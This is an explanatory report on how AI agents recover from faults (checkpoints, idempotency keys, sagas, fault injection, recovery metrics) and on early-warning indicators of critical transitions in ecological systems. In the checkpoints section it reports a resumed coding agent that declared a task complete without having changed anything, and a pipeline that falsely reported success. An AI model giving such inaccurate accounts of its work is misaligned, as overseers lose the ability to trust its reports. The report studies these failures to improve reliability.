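### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

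Suppose a project file has one backup. Deleting either copy is reversible, because anyone can restore it from the other. An agent that deletes both destroys the project, yet a reviewer who considers each deletion separately could approve both.

The definition from automated planning explains what went wrong. If each action has a reverse plan in the state where the agent takes it, and nothing else changes, the agent can return to the start by carrying out the reverse plans in the opposite order. Deleting the file has a reverse plan only while the backup exists. A gate therefore has to judge each action in the state left by earlier actions, rather than rely on a fixed label for the tool.

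A reversible action can also become irreversible as time passes, without any further action. Suppose that on Monday an agent cuts the retention period for all backups from 30 days to one and then overwrites a file. Both steps can be undone that day. By Wednesday, someone can still restore the retention setting, but the last good copy of the file has expired.

Information can also escape through steps that change nothing. If an agent reads a price list and then opens a web page whose address contains the prices, it has disclosed them, although both steps look like reads. Waghmare and Sufi's rule for web requests covers this case because it depends on what the agent has already read.

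Small losses can add up too. Ten flight changes that each score 0.855 in POLAR also score 0.855 together, because POLAR counts only the weakest step. But the customer may have to pay ten fare differences. POLAR adds up the losses in a separate total, but uses that total only to choose between undo plans that have already passed. A limit on the total would let POLAR refuse the tenth change even though each change passes on its own.

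## How agent systems recover from faults, and how this is tested

A reversibility label or an undo plan is only a prediction. When something does go wrong, the repair depends on checkpoints of the agent's own state, rollback of data, and compensating steps for effects that have already left the system. Suppose a company's agent books a trip for an employee who is visiting a client:

1. It writes a plan with the dates, hotel and flight.
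2. It adds the trip to the company's travel database.
3. It reserves a hotel room, which the company can cancel for $40.
4. It pays $600 for a flight, of which the airline would refund $450.
5. It emails the itinerary to the client.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's working state that a new process can continue from if the old one crashes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends saving the plan, the progress so far, the tool results and a log of events as separate records, because a transcript of the conversation mixes them together. If the booking agent crashes after step 2, its replacement can load these records and continue with the hotel booking.

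An intact checkpoint can still list work that was never done. Jarmak describes a coding agent that resumed with a nearly finished task list, although the earlier attempt had changed nothing. The resumed agent ticked off the remaining items and declared the task complete, again without changing anything. The booking agent could make the same mistake if its checkpoint listed the hotel as reserved only because the agent had reported it. Jarmak therefore wants proof of each step to come from outside the agent. For a hotel, that could be the confirmation number.

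Someone also has to pick a checkpoint from before the mistake, which is hard if the mistake didn't cause a crash. Jarmak cites a test by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that used failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Current models may do better.

### How a restored agent pays twice

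Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent but not the outside world. Suppose the airline accepts the $600 and the agent crashes before recording the payment. The replacement agent loads a checkpoint that shows the flight as unpaid, so it pays again.

Payment services can guard against duplicate charges with an idempotency key, a reference that stays the same when a program repeats a request. A service that receives the same key twice returns the first receipt instead of charging again. This fails if the agent makes up the key itself, because a language model is likely to write a different one after a restart.

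Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested whether restoring an agent from a checkpoint can duplicate a transaction, using a simulated bank and an agent running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate transaction, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The researchers placed each checkpoint just before the critical action, so the result doesn't show how often agents crash at that moment, but it does show that the bank's duplicate check gave no protection when they did. None of the 12 agent frameworks the researchers surveyed guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

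The remedy is for ordinary software to create the key and save it before the request goes out. Jarmak's example is "run-42/step-9", which stays the same however often the agent retries that step. A key that identified only the employee would also block a legitimate second flight booking, and a new key for each attempt would not block duplicates.

Some services don't accept such keys. In that case, the company's software can look for the payment in the airline's records. If it still can't tell whether the payment went through, it can stop and ask a person. Jarmak killed two versions of a software pipeline just after each had requested a merge (adding a change to the main code). The simple version requested the merge again and reported success. The guarded version requested it only once, alerted a person and marked the run as failed. The simple version would score higher on a test that counted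 only successful runs.

### Rollback of data

A database can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. A backup can restore an earlier version of the database after the transaction has finished. Either can remove the trip from the travel database, but this doesn't change anything at the hotel or the airline, or in a copy that the finance department has already downloaded.

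Rollback depends on access rights too. Jarmak's rule is that no credential the agent can reach should let it delete or overwrite backups, or shorten how long the company keeps them. The rule also covers credentials the agent could reach indirectly, such as a stored administrator password or a stray access token like the one in the PocketOS case. A company can check that it meets the rule by trying to delete a test copy with the agent's account and confirming that the system blocks the attempt.

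### Compensating steps, from sagas to agents

In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long database job into smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and pairing them with compensating transactions, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system then completes one of two sequences:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

The second sequence applies if the job fails after step j. Because the transactions are smaller, other users don't have to wait for the whole job to finish, but they can see and act on a half-finished job.

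If the client calls off the meeting after step 4, the booking agent can cancel the flight, then the hotel, and then remove the trip from the database. The company loses $150 on the flight and $40 on the hotel, a residual loss of $190. After step 5, the client also has an itinerary that is no longer valid, and the agent can't unsend the email. Sending the email last at least means that the client doesn't receive an itinerary if an earlier step fails. A compensating step can also fail. If the hotel's booking system is down, the company needs a record that the hotel still has to be cancelled.

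SagaLLM (2025) applies the idea to planning by several AI agents. Ding and colleagues say it adds automatic compensation, checkpoints and separate agents that validate results. They object that it assumes a compensating step exists and the original state can be reconstructed, which isn't true for an irreversible effect such as the email. STRATUS (2025), a group of agents that repairs cloud services, has an agent whose only job is to undo. If a repair makes the service worse, the undo agent reverses it before the next attempt. This approach suits cloud settings because many have a previous value that an agent can restore.

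Sagas need a reliable record of which steps have finished. Jarmak reports that about 4% of Netflix's cloud deployments were failing because of temporary faults, even though its software already had retries and compensating steps. After Netflix moved the coordination into a workflow engine, which keeps that record outside the programs doing the work, the failure rate fell to 0.0001%. Netflix supplied the numbers itself and changed several things at once, and the system didn't involve AI agents.

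An agent can also recover by using other tools when one fails. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a program that keeps a map of tools and their costs. When a tool fails, the program calculates the lowest-cost route that avoids it. The program handled all 19 test scenarios correctly, including travel bookings, with nine language model calls in total. An agent that reasoned about every step needed 123 calls. A fixed workflow with fallbacks written in advance failed in three scenarios without reporting an error.

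Rerouting works well for a flight search but is risky for a payment. Bholani's program treats a tool that times out as having failed. If the first payment service charged the card before it timed out, a second service would have no record of the charge and would charge the card again.

Few researchers have worked on how agents recover from faults. Ding and colleagues found that 27 of the 435 works in their survey, or 6%, expose any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that revert the agent's memory, compensate for a half-finished task, or undo effects on the outside world, so probably far fewer could do anything about a flight that has already been paid for. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after the agent's state had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

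### Fault injection step by step

Jarmak's procedure for fault injection starts with a claim that a test could refute. For the booking agent, the claim might be that if its process dies during the flight payment, the booking resumes within five minutes, the company pays once, and the travel database ends in the same state as in a run without the fault.

The tester then chooses the faults, preferably ones that have happened in real use. Killing a process is easy to repeat, but it doesn't cover slow storage, late replies or damaged files. It also leaves out mistakes that don't cause a crash, which are the hardest to detect. To include one, the tester could change the flight date in the plan from 14 to 15 May and see whether the company's usual checks catch it.

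Next comes the timing. Jarmak recommends five moments for a crash, and for the flight payment they work out as follows:

| Moment of the crash | What the saved record shows | Correct recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request goes out | Not yet requested | Pay |
| After the request goes out, before the airline accepts it | Requested, no result | Ask the airline, or repeat the request with the same key |
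| After the airline accepts, before its reply arrives | Requested, no result | The same |
| After the reply arrives, before the agent's system saves it | Requested, no result | The same |
| After the system saves the reply | Paid | Go on to the email |

In the middle three rows the replacement finds the same record, although the company has paid in only two of them. A recovery procedure that always assumes the payment failed will pay twice in those two cases, and one that always assumes it succeeded will leave the employee without a flight in the third. A tester who crashes the agent only between steps would miss both errors. A crash "about two seconds in" could occur in any row, so Jarmak triggers each crash with a named event instead of a timer.

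The tester runs the booking once without a fault, for comparison, and then once with each fault. The test software must confirm that the crash happened at the intended moment, and it must not give the replacement any information the real system would lack. Jarmak also suggests testing a naive version that restarts the whole booking after every crash. If this version doesn't pay twice when the crash comes after the airline's acceptance, something is wrong with the test.

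Testing recovery from a single crash isn't enough, because recovery can change as faults accumulate. Jarmak cites experiments by Vogel and colleagues (2024), who repeatedly injected failures into three data-processing systems. The effect of a failure changed from one injection to the next, and the results contradicted earlier published comparisons. If recovery from the third crash takes twice as long as recovery from the first, an average over all three won't show the increase.

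Recovery procedures also need testing because they can cause harm themselves. Jarmak cites a study by Li, Cai and Lou (2026) of incidents in which the recovery action, rather than the original fault, caused the severe failure. For example, a clean-up routine that cancels duplicate bookings might cancel a colleague's seat on the same flight.

Finally, the tester records detection latency, recovery time and residual loss separately. Suppose the process dies at 0 seconds, a monitor detects the failure at 60, a replacement starts at 75, and the replacement completes the next correct step of the booking at 110. Detection latency is 60 seconds and recovery time is 110. A company that stopped timing when the replacement started would report a recovery time of 75 seconds. For residual loss, the tester counts missing and duplicate payments, adds any fees, and compares the database with the one from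 the fault-free run.

A person will probably be the one who notices the wrong flight date, and that may take days. Jarmak, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions and found that 91% of the agents' mistakes that were visibly resolved required an explicit correction from the user. That figure excludes mistakes that no user noticed. A test that includes only crashes measures how fast the monitoring software is, which may have little to do with how fast people notice an agent's mistakes.

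### What a reported result must name

A recovery time means little without the conditions behind it. Jarmak's list covers:

- the software versions, the deployment and its resource limits
- how often the system saves its state, and its rules for retries and timeouts
- the workload, including how many tasks run at once
- how outside services behaved during the test
- which faults the tester injected, and at what moments
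- the events that start and stop the clock

For an agent, the list should also include the model, its instructions and its tools. A company that switches models has to repeat the test even if the rest of the system stays the same.

The number of independent trials also matters. In one of Jarmak's own tests, a system passed all 13 checks after a crash, but the checks all followed the same crash, so they count as one successful recovery. With 95% confidence, one success in one trial rules out only recovery rates below 5%. Jarmak therefore claims only that the system behaved correctly in that trial.

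### MTTR-A

Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, adapts mean time to recovery to groups of agents. MTTR-A divides each recovery into three parts:

recovery time = time to detect + time to decide + time to execute

Recovering from a wrong flight date takes time to notice the error, to choose between changing the flight and cancelling the trip, and to make the change. Separating these times helps a company see whether it needs better checks, clearer rules about who decides, or faster tools.

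However, Or's formal definition measures recovery time from when the system detects the fault, which contradicts the first term of the sum. A wrong date that goes unnoticed for two days and takes ten minutes to fix would count as a ten-minute recovery.

The published results come from 200 semi-simulated runs. A program searched a collection of news articles and declared a fault when the best match scored below 0.6, or occasionally at random. It then chose one of four responses at random, with some more likely than others, and simulated the delays. The median recovery time was 6.2 seconds overall, ranging from 4.5 seconds for retrying a tool to 12.2 seconds for human approval. These figures largely reflect the simulation's built-in delays. A real approval could easily take an hour if the manager is in a meeting.

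Or also concludes that the system spent about 8% of its time on recovery. The average time between faults was 6.73 seconds, and Or's own formula for uptime gives

6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21) = 52%

so the system spent about 48% of its time recovering. The 8% comes from a different formula, 1 − 6.21/6.73, which gives a lower bound on uptime. A manager who relied on the 8% would believe that the agents were working normally 92% of the time, when the true figure was about half.

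### Expected Recovery Regret

In *Recoverability Has a Law*, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026) propose using how often an agent succeeds and how much effort it uses to predict how well it recovers. *Regret* here means how much worse an agent does than it would with the best possible response to the same faults. Each step adds to the agent's loss if it ends in an unresolved failure, and the text the model processes adds a smaller amount. Later steps count for less, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step.

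Nobody can calculate the regret directly, because nobody knows the best possible response. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu estimate it from an efficiency score. With a success rate of 0.8, a cost of 0.4 and a cost weight of 0.5:

efficiency = success / (1 + weight × cost) = 0.8 / (1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.667

predicted regret = (1 − efficiency) / (1 − 0.9) = 3.33

A cost of 0.4 means 40% of the cost of the most expensive run observed. Predicted regret runs from 0 to 10, and lower is better. The same agent's predicted regret would be 2 if its recoveries cost nothing, or 2.5 if it succeeded 90% of the time at the original cost. Eliminating the cost therefore lowers predicted regret more than ten additional percentage points of success would, but only because cost has a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 0.1, the extra success would lower it more.

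For five ways of handling faults, the predicted regrets, which ranged from 1.86 to 6.88, were within 5% of the observed ones, which ranged from 1.87 to 7.17. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that part of the match may come from how they measured observed regret, which was relative to the best policy they tested. By that definition, the best policy should have a regret of zero, which is hard to reconcile with the lowest observed figure of the five, 1.87. All the models tested had 8 to 32 billion parameters, so the formula is untested on the strongest current models.

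The paper uses "recovery rate" to mean the share of all runs that succeed, including runs with no fault. Suppose half of an agent's runs have no fault and all of those succeed, while the agent recovers in 60% of the others. Its "recovery rate" is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%, but its chance of recovering from a fault is 60%. If fewer runs had faults, the "recovery rate" would rise even if the agent got no better at recovering.

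The cost term counts only text processed by the model. A booking agent that paid for the flight twice would score well on this measure if the benchmark's checker didn't detect the second payment. The formula may help a developer compare ways of handling failed tool calls, but it doesn't measure the time or residual loss, which a company needs to know.

### Agreement between runs and success in recovery

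A recovery benchmark typically saves the state of an agent that has failed a task, then tries different ways of continuing from there. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined whether independent runs agree on the best recovery action, a common check on such benchmarks. They used 12 saved failures from RecoveryBench and three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The recovery actions were retrying, verifying the current result and handing over to another agent. Each model tried each action eight times on every failure, which made 864 attempts in total.

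When each run tried each action once, the runs of the model Luna agreed 85.4% of the time, but the actions they selected succeeded in 1.4% of later attempts. In every case of agreement, all three actions had failed in both runs, so they tied for best with a score of zero. If each action succeeds 2% of the time, there is an 89% chance (0.98⁶) that all six attempts in two runs will fail.

Testers can't infer the success rate from agreement, even when there are clear winners. Suppose two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time. The first wins a single comparison outright with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%, and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. If they succeed 20% and 10% of the time instead, the probabilities are still 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. Xu and colleagues prove that a tester who records only the winners can't distinguish the two cases, however many rounds they run.

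The reverse happened in a separate set of planning tasks, where agreement fell to about a fifth of its earlier level as the number of attempts per action rose from one to four, while success stayed at about 76%. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing agreement together with success rates and the share of comparisons in which everything failed. With their method, 128 runs per action were nearly always enough to prove which action was best when it led by 40 percentage points, but 512 were almost never enough when it led by six.

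The 1.4% figure is a poor estimate of how well current agents recover. In 487 of the 864 attempts, the model failed to follow the benchmark's protocol, and only 364 attempts reached the automatic checker. The 12 tasks were also ones an agent had already failed, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

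## How early-warning indicators of sudden change work

Early-warning indicators are meant to show how well a system can recover, based on its ordinary fluctuations in use instead of its response to injected faults. Ecologists and climate scientists developed them for systems such as lakes and ocean currents, which nobody can safely push to the point of collapse. The indicators rely on critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances before some critical transitions (abrupt shifts to another stable state).

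### The simplest model of a critical transition

The standard model has one state variable, x, and one number, μ, that stands for outside conditions:

dx/dt = μ − x²

If μ is positive, x stops changing at two values, √μ and −√μ. x moves towards √μ from any starting value above −√μ, so √μ is the stable state. If x starts below −√μ, it falls without limit, so −√μ is the ridge.

To find the return rate, let y be the distance from the stable state, so that x = √μ + y. Then

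dy/dt = μ − (√μ + y)² = −2√μ × y − y²

For a small disturbance, y² is negligible, and y shrinks at the return rate λ = 2√μ. As μ falls to zero, so does the return rate, and the stable state and the ridge meet. When μ is below zero, there is no stable state, and x decreases from any starting value. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's steady states.

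The shared database of customer records has a fold too if its agents keep creating new errors. With a new wrong records per hour, the earlier equation becomes

dx/dt = a − 2x + 0.02x²

| New errors per hour (a) | Normal number of wrong records | Ridge | Return rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 20 | 80 | 1.2 |
| 48 | 40 | 60 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Above 50 new errors an hour, the checker can't keep up and the number of wrong records grows until someone intervenes.

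### Why reversing the cause may not reverse the shift

Suppose the agents create 55 errors an hour for long enough that the database reaches 90 wrong records. The company then cuts the rate to 32, where the database used to stay stable at 20 wrong records. The ridge at that rate is 80 wrong records, so the number keeps growing. The company would have to cut the rate below 18 to move the ridge above 90. Once there are more than 100 wrong records, even cutting the rate to zero isn't enough, and someone has to correct records directly.

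A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history as well as on current conditions. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) uses a model of grazed vegetation that has two thresholds. When the grazing rate rises above 2.604, the vegetation collapses from a biomass of about 4.8 to 0.4. With the paper's settings, it recovers only if the grazing rate falls below about 1.79. A manager who then cuts grazing from 2.7 to 2.5 will see almost no improvement, even though the vegetation was healthy at 2.5 before the collapse.

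### What an observer sees

Real systems are never quite at rest, so the model needs random disturbances. Near the stable state,

dy/dt = −λy + noise of strength σ

The variance V of y settles where two effects balance. Recovery shrinks y at rate λ, and therefore shrinks V, which depends on y², at rate 2λ. Noise adds σ² to V per unit of time. In balance,

2λV = σ²

V = σ²/(2λ)

Lag-one autocorrelation is the correlation between each reading and the next. Over the interval Δt between readings, a deviation shrinks to exp(−λΔt) times its original size, and the noise that arrives in the meantime is independent of it. The autocorrelation is therefore exp(−λΔt). *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) derives the same two results by solving the equation in full.

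With daily readings and constant noise, the indicators change as follows:

| μ | Return rate λ per day | Variance compared with the start | Lag-one autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.0625 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 0.0025 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 |

When the return rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per day, the variance grows tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. But by then conditions have moved 99% of the way to the threshold. When they were three-quarters of the way there, the variance had only doubled.

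The autocorrelation also depends on the time between readings. With monthly readings, the same tenfold slowdown would raise it only from zero to 0.05, because disturbances would still fade almost completely between readings. With hourly readings, it would rise from 0.96 to almost 1.00. Both changes are hard to detect.

The formulas stop working just before the threshold, because noise can carry the system over the ridge early. If σ is 0.02, the distance from the stable state to the ridge is about 71 standard deviations in the first row of the table and just over two in the last, where the system would probably tip within weeks even if conditions stopped getting worse.

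### From a time series to a warning

To calculate the indicators from real data, Dakos and colleagues recommend starting with readings taken at equal intervals before any suspected shift. Filling gaps by interpolation can create false correlation. The analyst then removes trends and seasonal cycles, usually by subtracting a smoothed version of the series, because these also produce variance and autocorrelation. The indicators are calculated from what remains.

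Next, the analyst calculates the indicator over a moving window. With 1,000 daily readings and a 500-day window, the first value covers days 1 to 500, the second covers days 2 to 501, and so on.

Finally, the analyst tests whether these values rise over time, usually with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / all pairs

If the indicator takes the values 0.40, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.52, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A τ of 1 means every value is higher than all earlier ones.

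Dakos and colleagues tried this on their grazing model, raising the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps. The vegetation collapsed at about step 970. Using the data up to that point and a window half as long as that data, they found a τ of 0.94 for autocorrelation.

A high τ is weaker evidence than it looks because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data. If a few large disturbances fall late in the series, many successive windows will include them and the indicator will drift upwards. *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ* (Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu, 2022) reports simulations of 400 series from the grazing model with conditions held constant. A τ that ranked in the top 10% of results when the window covered 5% of the series ranked only in the top 40% when the window covered 50%. An analyst who picks a long window therefore needs a much higher τ before suspecting that a sudden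 change is approaching.

Short windows make autocorrelation estimates noisy, which can hide a real change. An autocorrelation of 0.37 calculated from 100 readings has a standard error of about 0.09. If the return rate falls from 1 to 0.8 per day, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.45, an increase smaller than the standard error.

With too little smoothing, the smoothed curve follows the data so closely that subtracting it removes the slow fluctuations the analyst is looking for. With too much, part of the trend stays in. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, which looks for the indicators before financial crashes, lists four settings an analyst must choose: the amount of smoothing, the length of the window, and the length and end point of the stretch used to calculate τ. The ranges it tested allow about 1.3 million combinations. Anyone who reports results from a single combination should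 show that the others give similar results.

To judge whether a τ is higher than chance would produce, Dakos and colleagues fitted their data with a simple statistical model that has no approaching transition, generated 1,000 artificial series from it, and calculated τ for each. Chen and colleagues prefer a faster formula that corrects for the overlap between windows and gave similar results. They warn against misreading either test, since a p-value of 0.1% means that a steady system would rarely produce such a trend, not that a transition is 99.9% likely.

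More data helps, but it takes a lot. Chen and colleagues also simulated systems approaching the threshold. With 2,000 or more readings, most values of τ were positive. With 200 or fewer readings over the same period, positive and negative values were about equally common, as they would be for random data.

### Flickering, several variables and trained classifiers

Flickering occurs when disturbances in a very noisy system push it back and forth between two stable states several times before it shifts for good. An analyst can look for two separate peaks in the distribution of readings. Dakos and colleagues note that flickering shows that a second state exists, but is not strictly an early warning, since the system has already changed state.

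Analysts can combine several variables into one indicator. *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions* (2019) uses the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction in which the variables fluctuate most. This can reveal a joint fluctuation that is hard to see in any single variable.

A newer approach is to simulate thousands of systems and train a classifier to distinguish those approaching a transition from those that are not. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026), such classifiers can detect patterns that variance and autocorrelation do not show. However, a classifier learns only from the transitions its developers simulated, so it may do badly on a real system that changes in some other way.

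### What the theory requires

Early-warning indicators require conditions to change slowly. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) states this requirement in terms of three time scales. The noise has to vary much faster than the system recovers, and the system has to recover much faster than conditions change. Otherwise, the indicators reflect conditions that have already passed. For instance, when Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024) quickly raised the power of a laser in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, the laser recovered most slowly after it had crossed the threshold. The requirement is hardest to meet near the threshold, where recovery takes longest.

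The formulas assume that disturbances are small and steady. They leave out y², so they hold only near the stable state, and they treat the noise as constant. If σ² doubles, the variance doubles even though the system recovers as fast as before. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add that changing the measuring instrument can have a similar effect. Autocorrelation is a partial check because it doesn't depend on σ, but *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) notes that noise whose own correlations change can imitate critical slowing down.

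Rising variance and autocorrelation can warn of a bifurcation only if the return rate falls as the threshold approaches. In the original shared database, for example, faster-spreading errors brought the ridge closer, but the return rate near zero errors stayed at 2 per hour, so neither indicator would have changed. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes systems in which recovery gets faster before the shift, and variance and autocorrelation fall. A test for a rise alone would miss these shifts.

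Early warning depends on which variable is observed, because slowing down affects some variables more than others. Boettiger and colleagues describe a population model, studied by Boerlijst and colleagues, in which variance and autocorrelation rose only among juveniles, so counting adults would have given no warning. Even among juveniles, they rose only if the random disturbances affected juveniles alone.

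Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show how unrelated fluctuations can hide a warning. Suppose a reading is the sum of a variable that is slowing down and a stable one whose variance is ten times as large at the start. When the variance of the first variable doubles, the total variance rises from 11 to 12, or 9%. When it has grown tenfold, the total is 20, still less than double its starting value. An analyst who mistakes the reading for the slowing variable will think the threshold is further away than it is.

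The same problem affects attempts to predict when a transition will happen. In the simplest model, μ = λ²/4, so if the return rate λ drops from 1 to 0.8 per day over 100 days, μ drops from 0.25 to 0.16. At that pace, μ reaches zero after another 178 days. That date holds only if conditions keep changing at the same speed, the system has a fold, and noise doesn't tip it first.

### Abrupt changes that escape the indicators

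*Tipping points in open systems* (2011) distinguishes transitions caused by a bifurcation, by noise and by the speed of change. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add large shocks as a fourth cause. Of these causes, only bifurcations reliably produce critical slowing down, and not all of them do.

Early-warning indicators may show that a system is closer to the threshold for sudden change, but they can't predict a shock, such as the fault that created 120 wrong records in the shared database.

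In a noise-induced transition, conditions stay the same, but an unlucky run of ordinary disturbances pushes the system over the ridge. The average wait grows exponentially with the ratio of the ridge's height to the noise intensity σ², so a modest increase in noise can make a very rare event likely. If conditions are also getting worse, both causes contribute, and the indicators can then show that a chance transition is becoming more likely.

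A rate-induced transition happens when conditions change too fast for the system to follow. Suppose μ stays constant but the stable state itself moves upwards at speed v:

dx/dt = μ − (x − vt)²

With y = x − vt as the position relative to the moving conditions, this becomes

dy/dt = (μ − v) − y²

If the speed of change, v, is less than μ, the system follows the moving stable state at a distance. If v is greater than μ, the system falls behind, crosses the ridge and never catches up. Yet if the change had stopped at any moment before that crossing, the system would have settled at a stable state with an unchanged return rate of 2√μ. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes therefore expect no slowing down before such a transition, which is right if v jumps suddenly. In this model, however, a gradual rise in v would produce a warning, because the return rate around the moving state is 2√(μ − v), which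 falls as v approaches μ.

### Slowing down before harmless changes

A system can also recover more slowly from disturbances when no abrupt change is coming. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model in which prey decline smoothly as predators eat more of them. Variance and autocorrelation rise and then fall, although there is no threshold. Other systems recover more slowly before they start to oscillate slightly around their old state, and they stop oscillating once conditions return to normal.

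The indicators can even rise when the return rate doesn't change. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) finds this in systems where some variables affect others much more strongly than the others affect them. For example, suppose that in the earlier model of an agent's false notes and wrong records, each false note starts to cause five wrong records a day instead of 2.5, while each wrong record adds 0.05 false notes a day instead of 0.1. The return rate is still 0.5 per day. With equal noise in both variables, the variance of wrong records more than triples and their daily autocorrelation rises from 0.73 to 0.78. The company has good reason to investigate the extra errors, but the system is no closer to a threshold.

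## How well early-warning indicators have predicted real transitions

In theory, early-warning indicators can miss a transition or rise when none is coming. They have predicted transitions well in laboratory populations that researchers pushed slowly towards collapse, but much less well in lakes, beehives and human brains, where nobody controlled the conditions.

### Laboratory populations

The clearest success comes from an experiment on yeast, reported in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012). The researchers grew the yeast in sucrose, a sugar that it breaks down outside the cell. Each cell therefore feeds partly on sugar that its neighbours have broken down, so sparse populations grow poorly. Every day the researchers moved a small part of each population into fresh sucrose and discarded the rest. At a dilution factor of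 750, for example, they kept one part in 750.

The researchers tested eight dilution factors and many starting densities, so they could locate the threshold by experiment instead of inferring it from a model. At dilution factors between about 500 and 1,600, dense populations survived and sparse ones died out. Above that range, every population collapsed.

They then tracked at least 46 copies of the population for five days at each dilution factor. Closer to the threshold, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) more than quadrupled. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated rose from under two days to more than a week. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that some researchers had proposed as another indicator, did not change systematically.

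In a separate test, Dai and colleagues added salt for one day. Populations at low dilution factors recovered and those at higher ones died out, as the theory predicts. The highest dilution factor in this test was 825, but the fluctuations did not grow substantially until about 1,000, so a large shock could destroy populations whose indicators had barely changed.

The dilution factor stayed constant for each population, so the experiment compared safer populations with riskier ones rather than forecasting when a deteriorating population would collapse. *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (Veraart, Faassen and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on cyanobacteria, which collapse when the light exceeds a critical level. As the light approached that level, the population recovered more slowly from small disturbances and its autocorrelation rose. The paper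 concludes that such indicators may make it possible to rank systems from resilient to fragile, but that random disturbances make it impossible to predict when a system will tip.

Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, came closer to forecasting. They fed populations of a single-celled predator about 300 prey a day, then cut the supply to zero over 10, 15 or 20 days for 26 of them and kept the other 11 on full rations. All 26 underfed populations died out. They combined up to seven indicators into a single score, tested all 127 possible combinations, and counted a warning whenever the score rose far enough above its running average.

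A threshold of one standard deviation gave warnings up to 16 days before the population's growth failed, but more than 50% of them were false positives. A threshold of two standard deviations cut false positives to about 10% and still detected up to 65% of collapses. The most reliable score combined the variation in population size with the mean and spread of the predators' body size.

These figures are probably optimistic, because Clements and Ozgul chose the best of 127 scores using the same populations they used to measure its success. They also warn that a fixed threshold fails on long records, since even a stable system will eventually cross it. If readings from a stable system were independent and normally distributed, each would have a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations above the mean. In 100 readings, the chance of at least one false warning would be 90%.

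### A whole lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the indicators on an entire lake dominated by small fish. They added 42 largemouth bass, a predator, in 2008 and 2009. The bass bred, and by late summer 2010 they had reduced the small fish to about the level in a neighbouring lake that bass already dominated. The researchers left the neighbouring lake alone for comparison.

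They measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, every five minutes in both lakes, and calculated the main indicators from the previous 28 days of daily values. In 2009 and early 2010, variance was at times much higher in the altered lake than in the other. The altered lake's return rate also fell close to zero, and its autocorrelation rose close to one.

The warnings came more than a year before the food web had finished changing, but after the change had begun with the first addition of bass in July 2008. A lake manager would have learned that a change was under way, but the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed it.

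Carpenter and colleagues say they created ideal conditions for detection. They changed the lake slowly, sampled it often and had a second lake with the same weather. They also had a model of the altered lake, which had predicted when the indicators should rise. They altered only one lake, so the experiment shows that the method can work outside a laboratory but not how often it will.

### Nine lakes without an experiment

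In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) used long plankton records from nine lakes to find out how often the indicators work in ordinary monitoring data. To decide which lakes had gone through a critical transition, they first looked for an abrupt change over time, an abrupt response to a small change in temperature or nutrients, two distinct levels of plankton, and signs of hysteresis.

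O'Brien and colleagues examined 18 cases (plant and animal plankton in each lake), and only four qualified. The animal plankton in Lake Mendota, for instance, did not qualify because it changed abruptly but not at any matching threshold in its environment. The researchers call their classification a best guess, because some other kinds of abrupt change look the same unless conditions later reverse.

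They then tested the indicators on 44 series from before a critical transition and 242 series without one. For each method, they removed trends and seasonal cycles in the way that worked best on the lakes that did change. The table shows the estimated chance that each method classified a series correctly.

| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several variables, window that grows with the record | 59% | 71% |
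| One variable, window that grows with the record | 57% | 67% |
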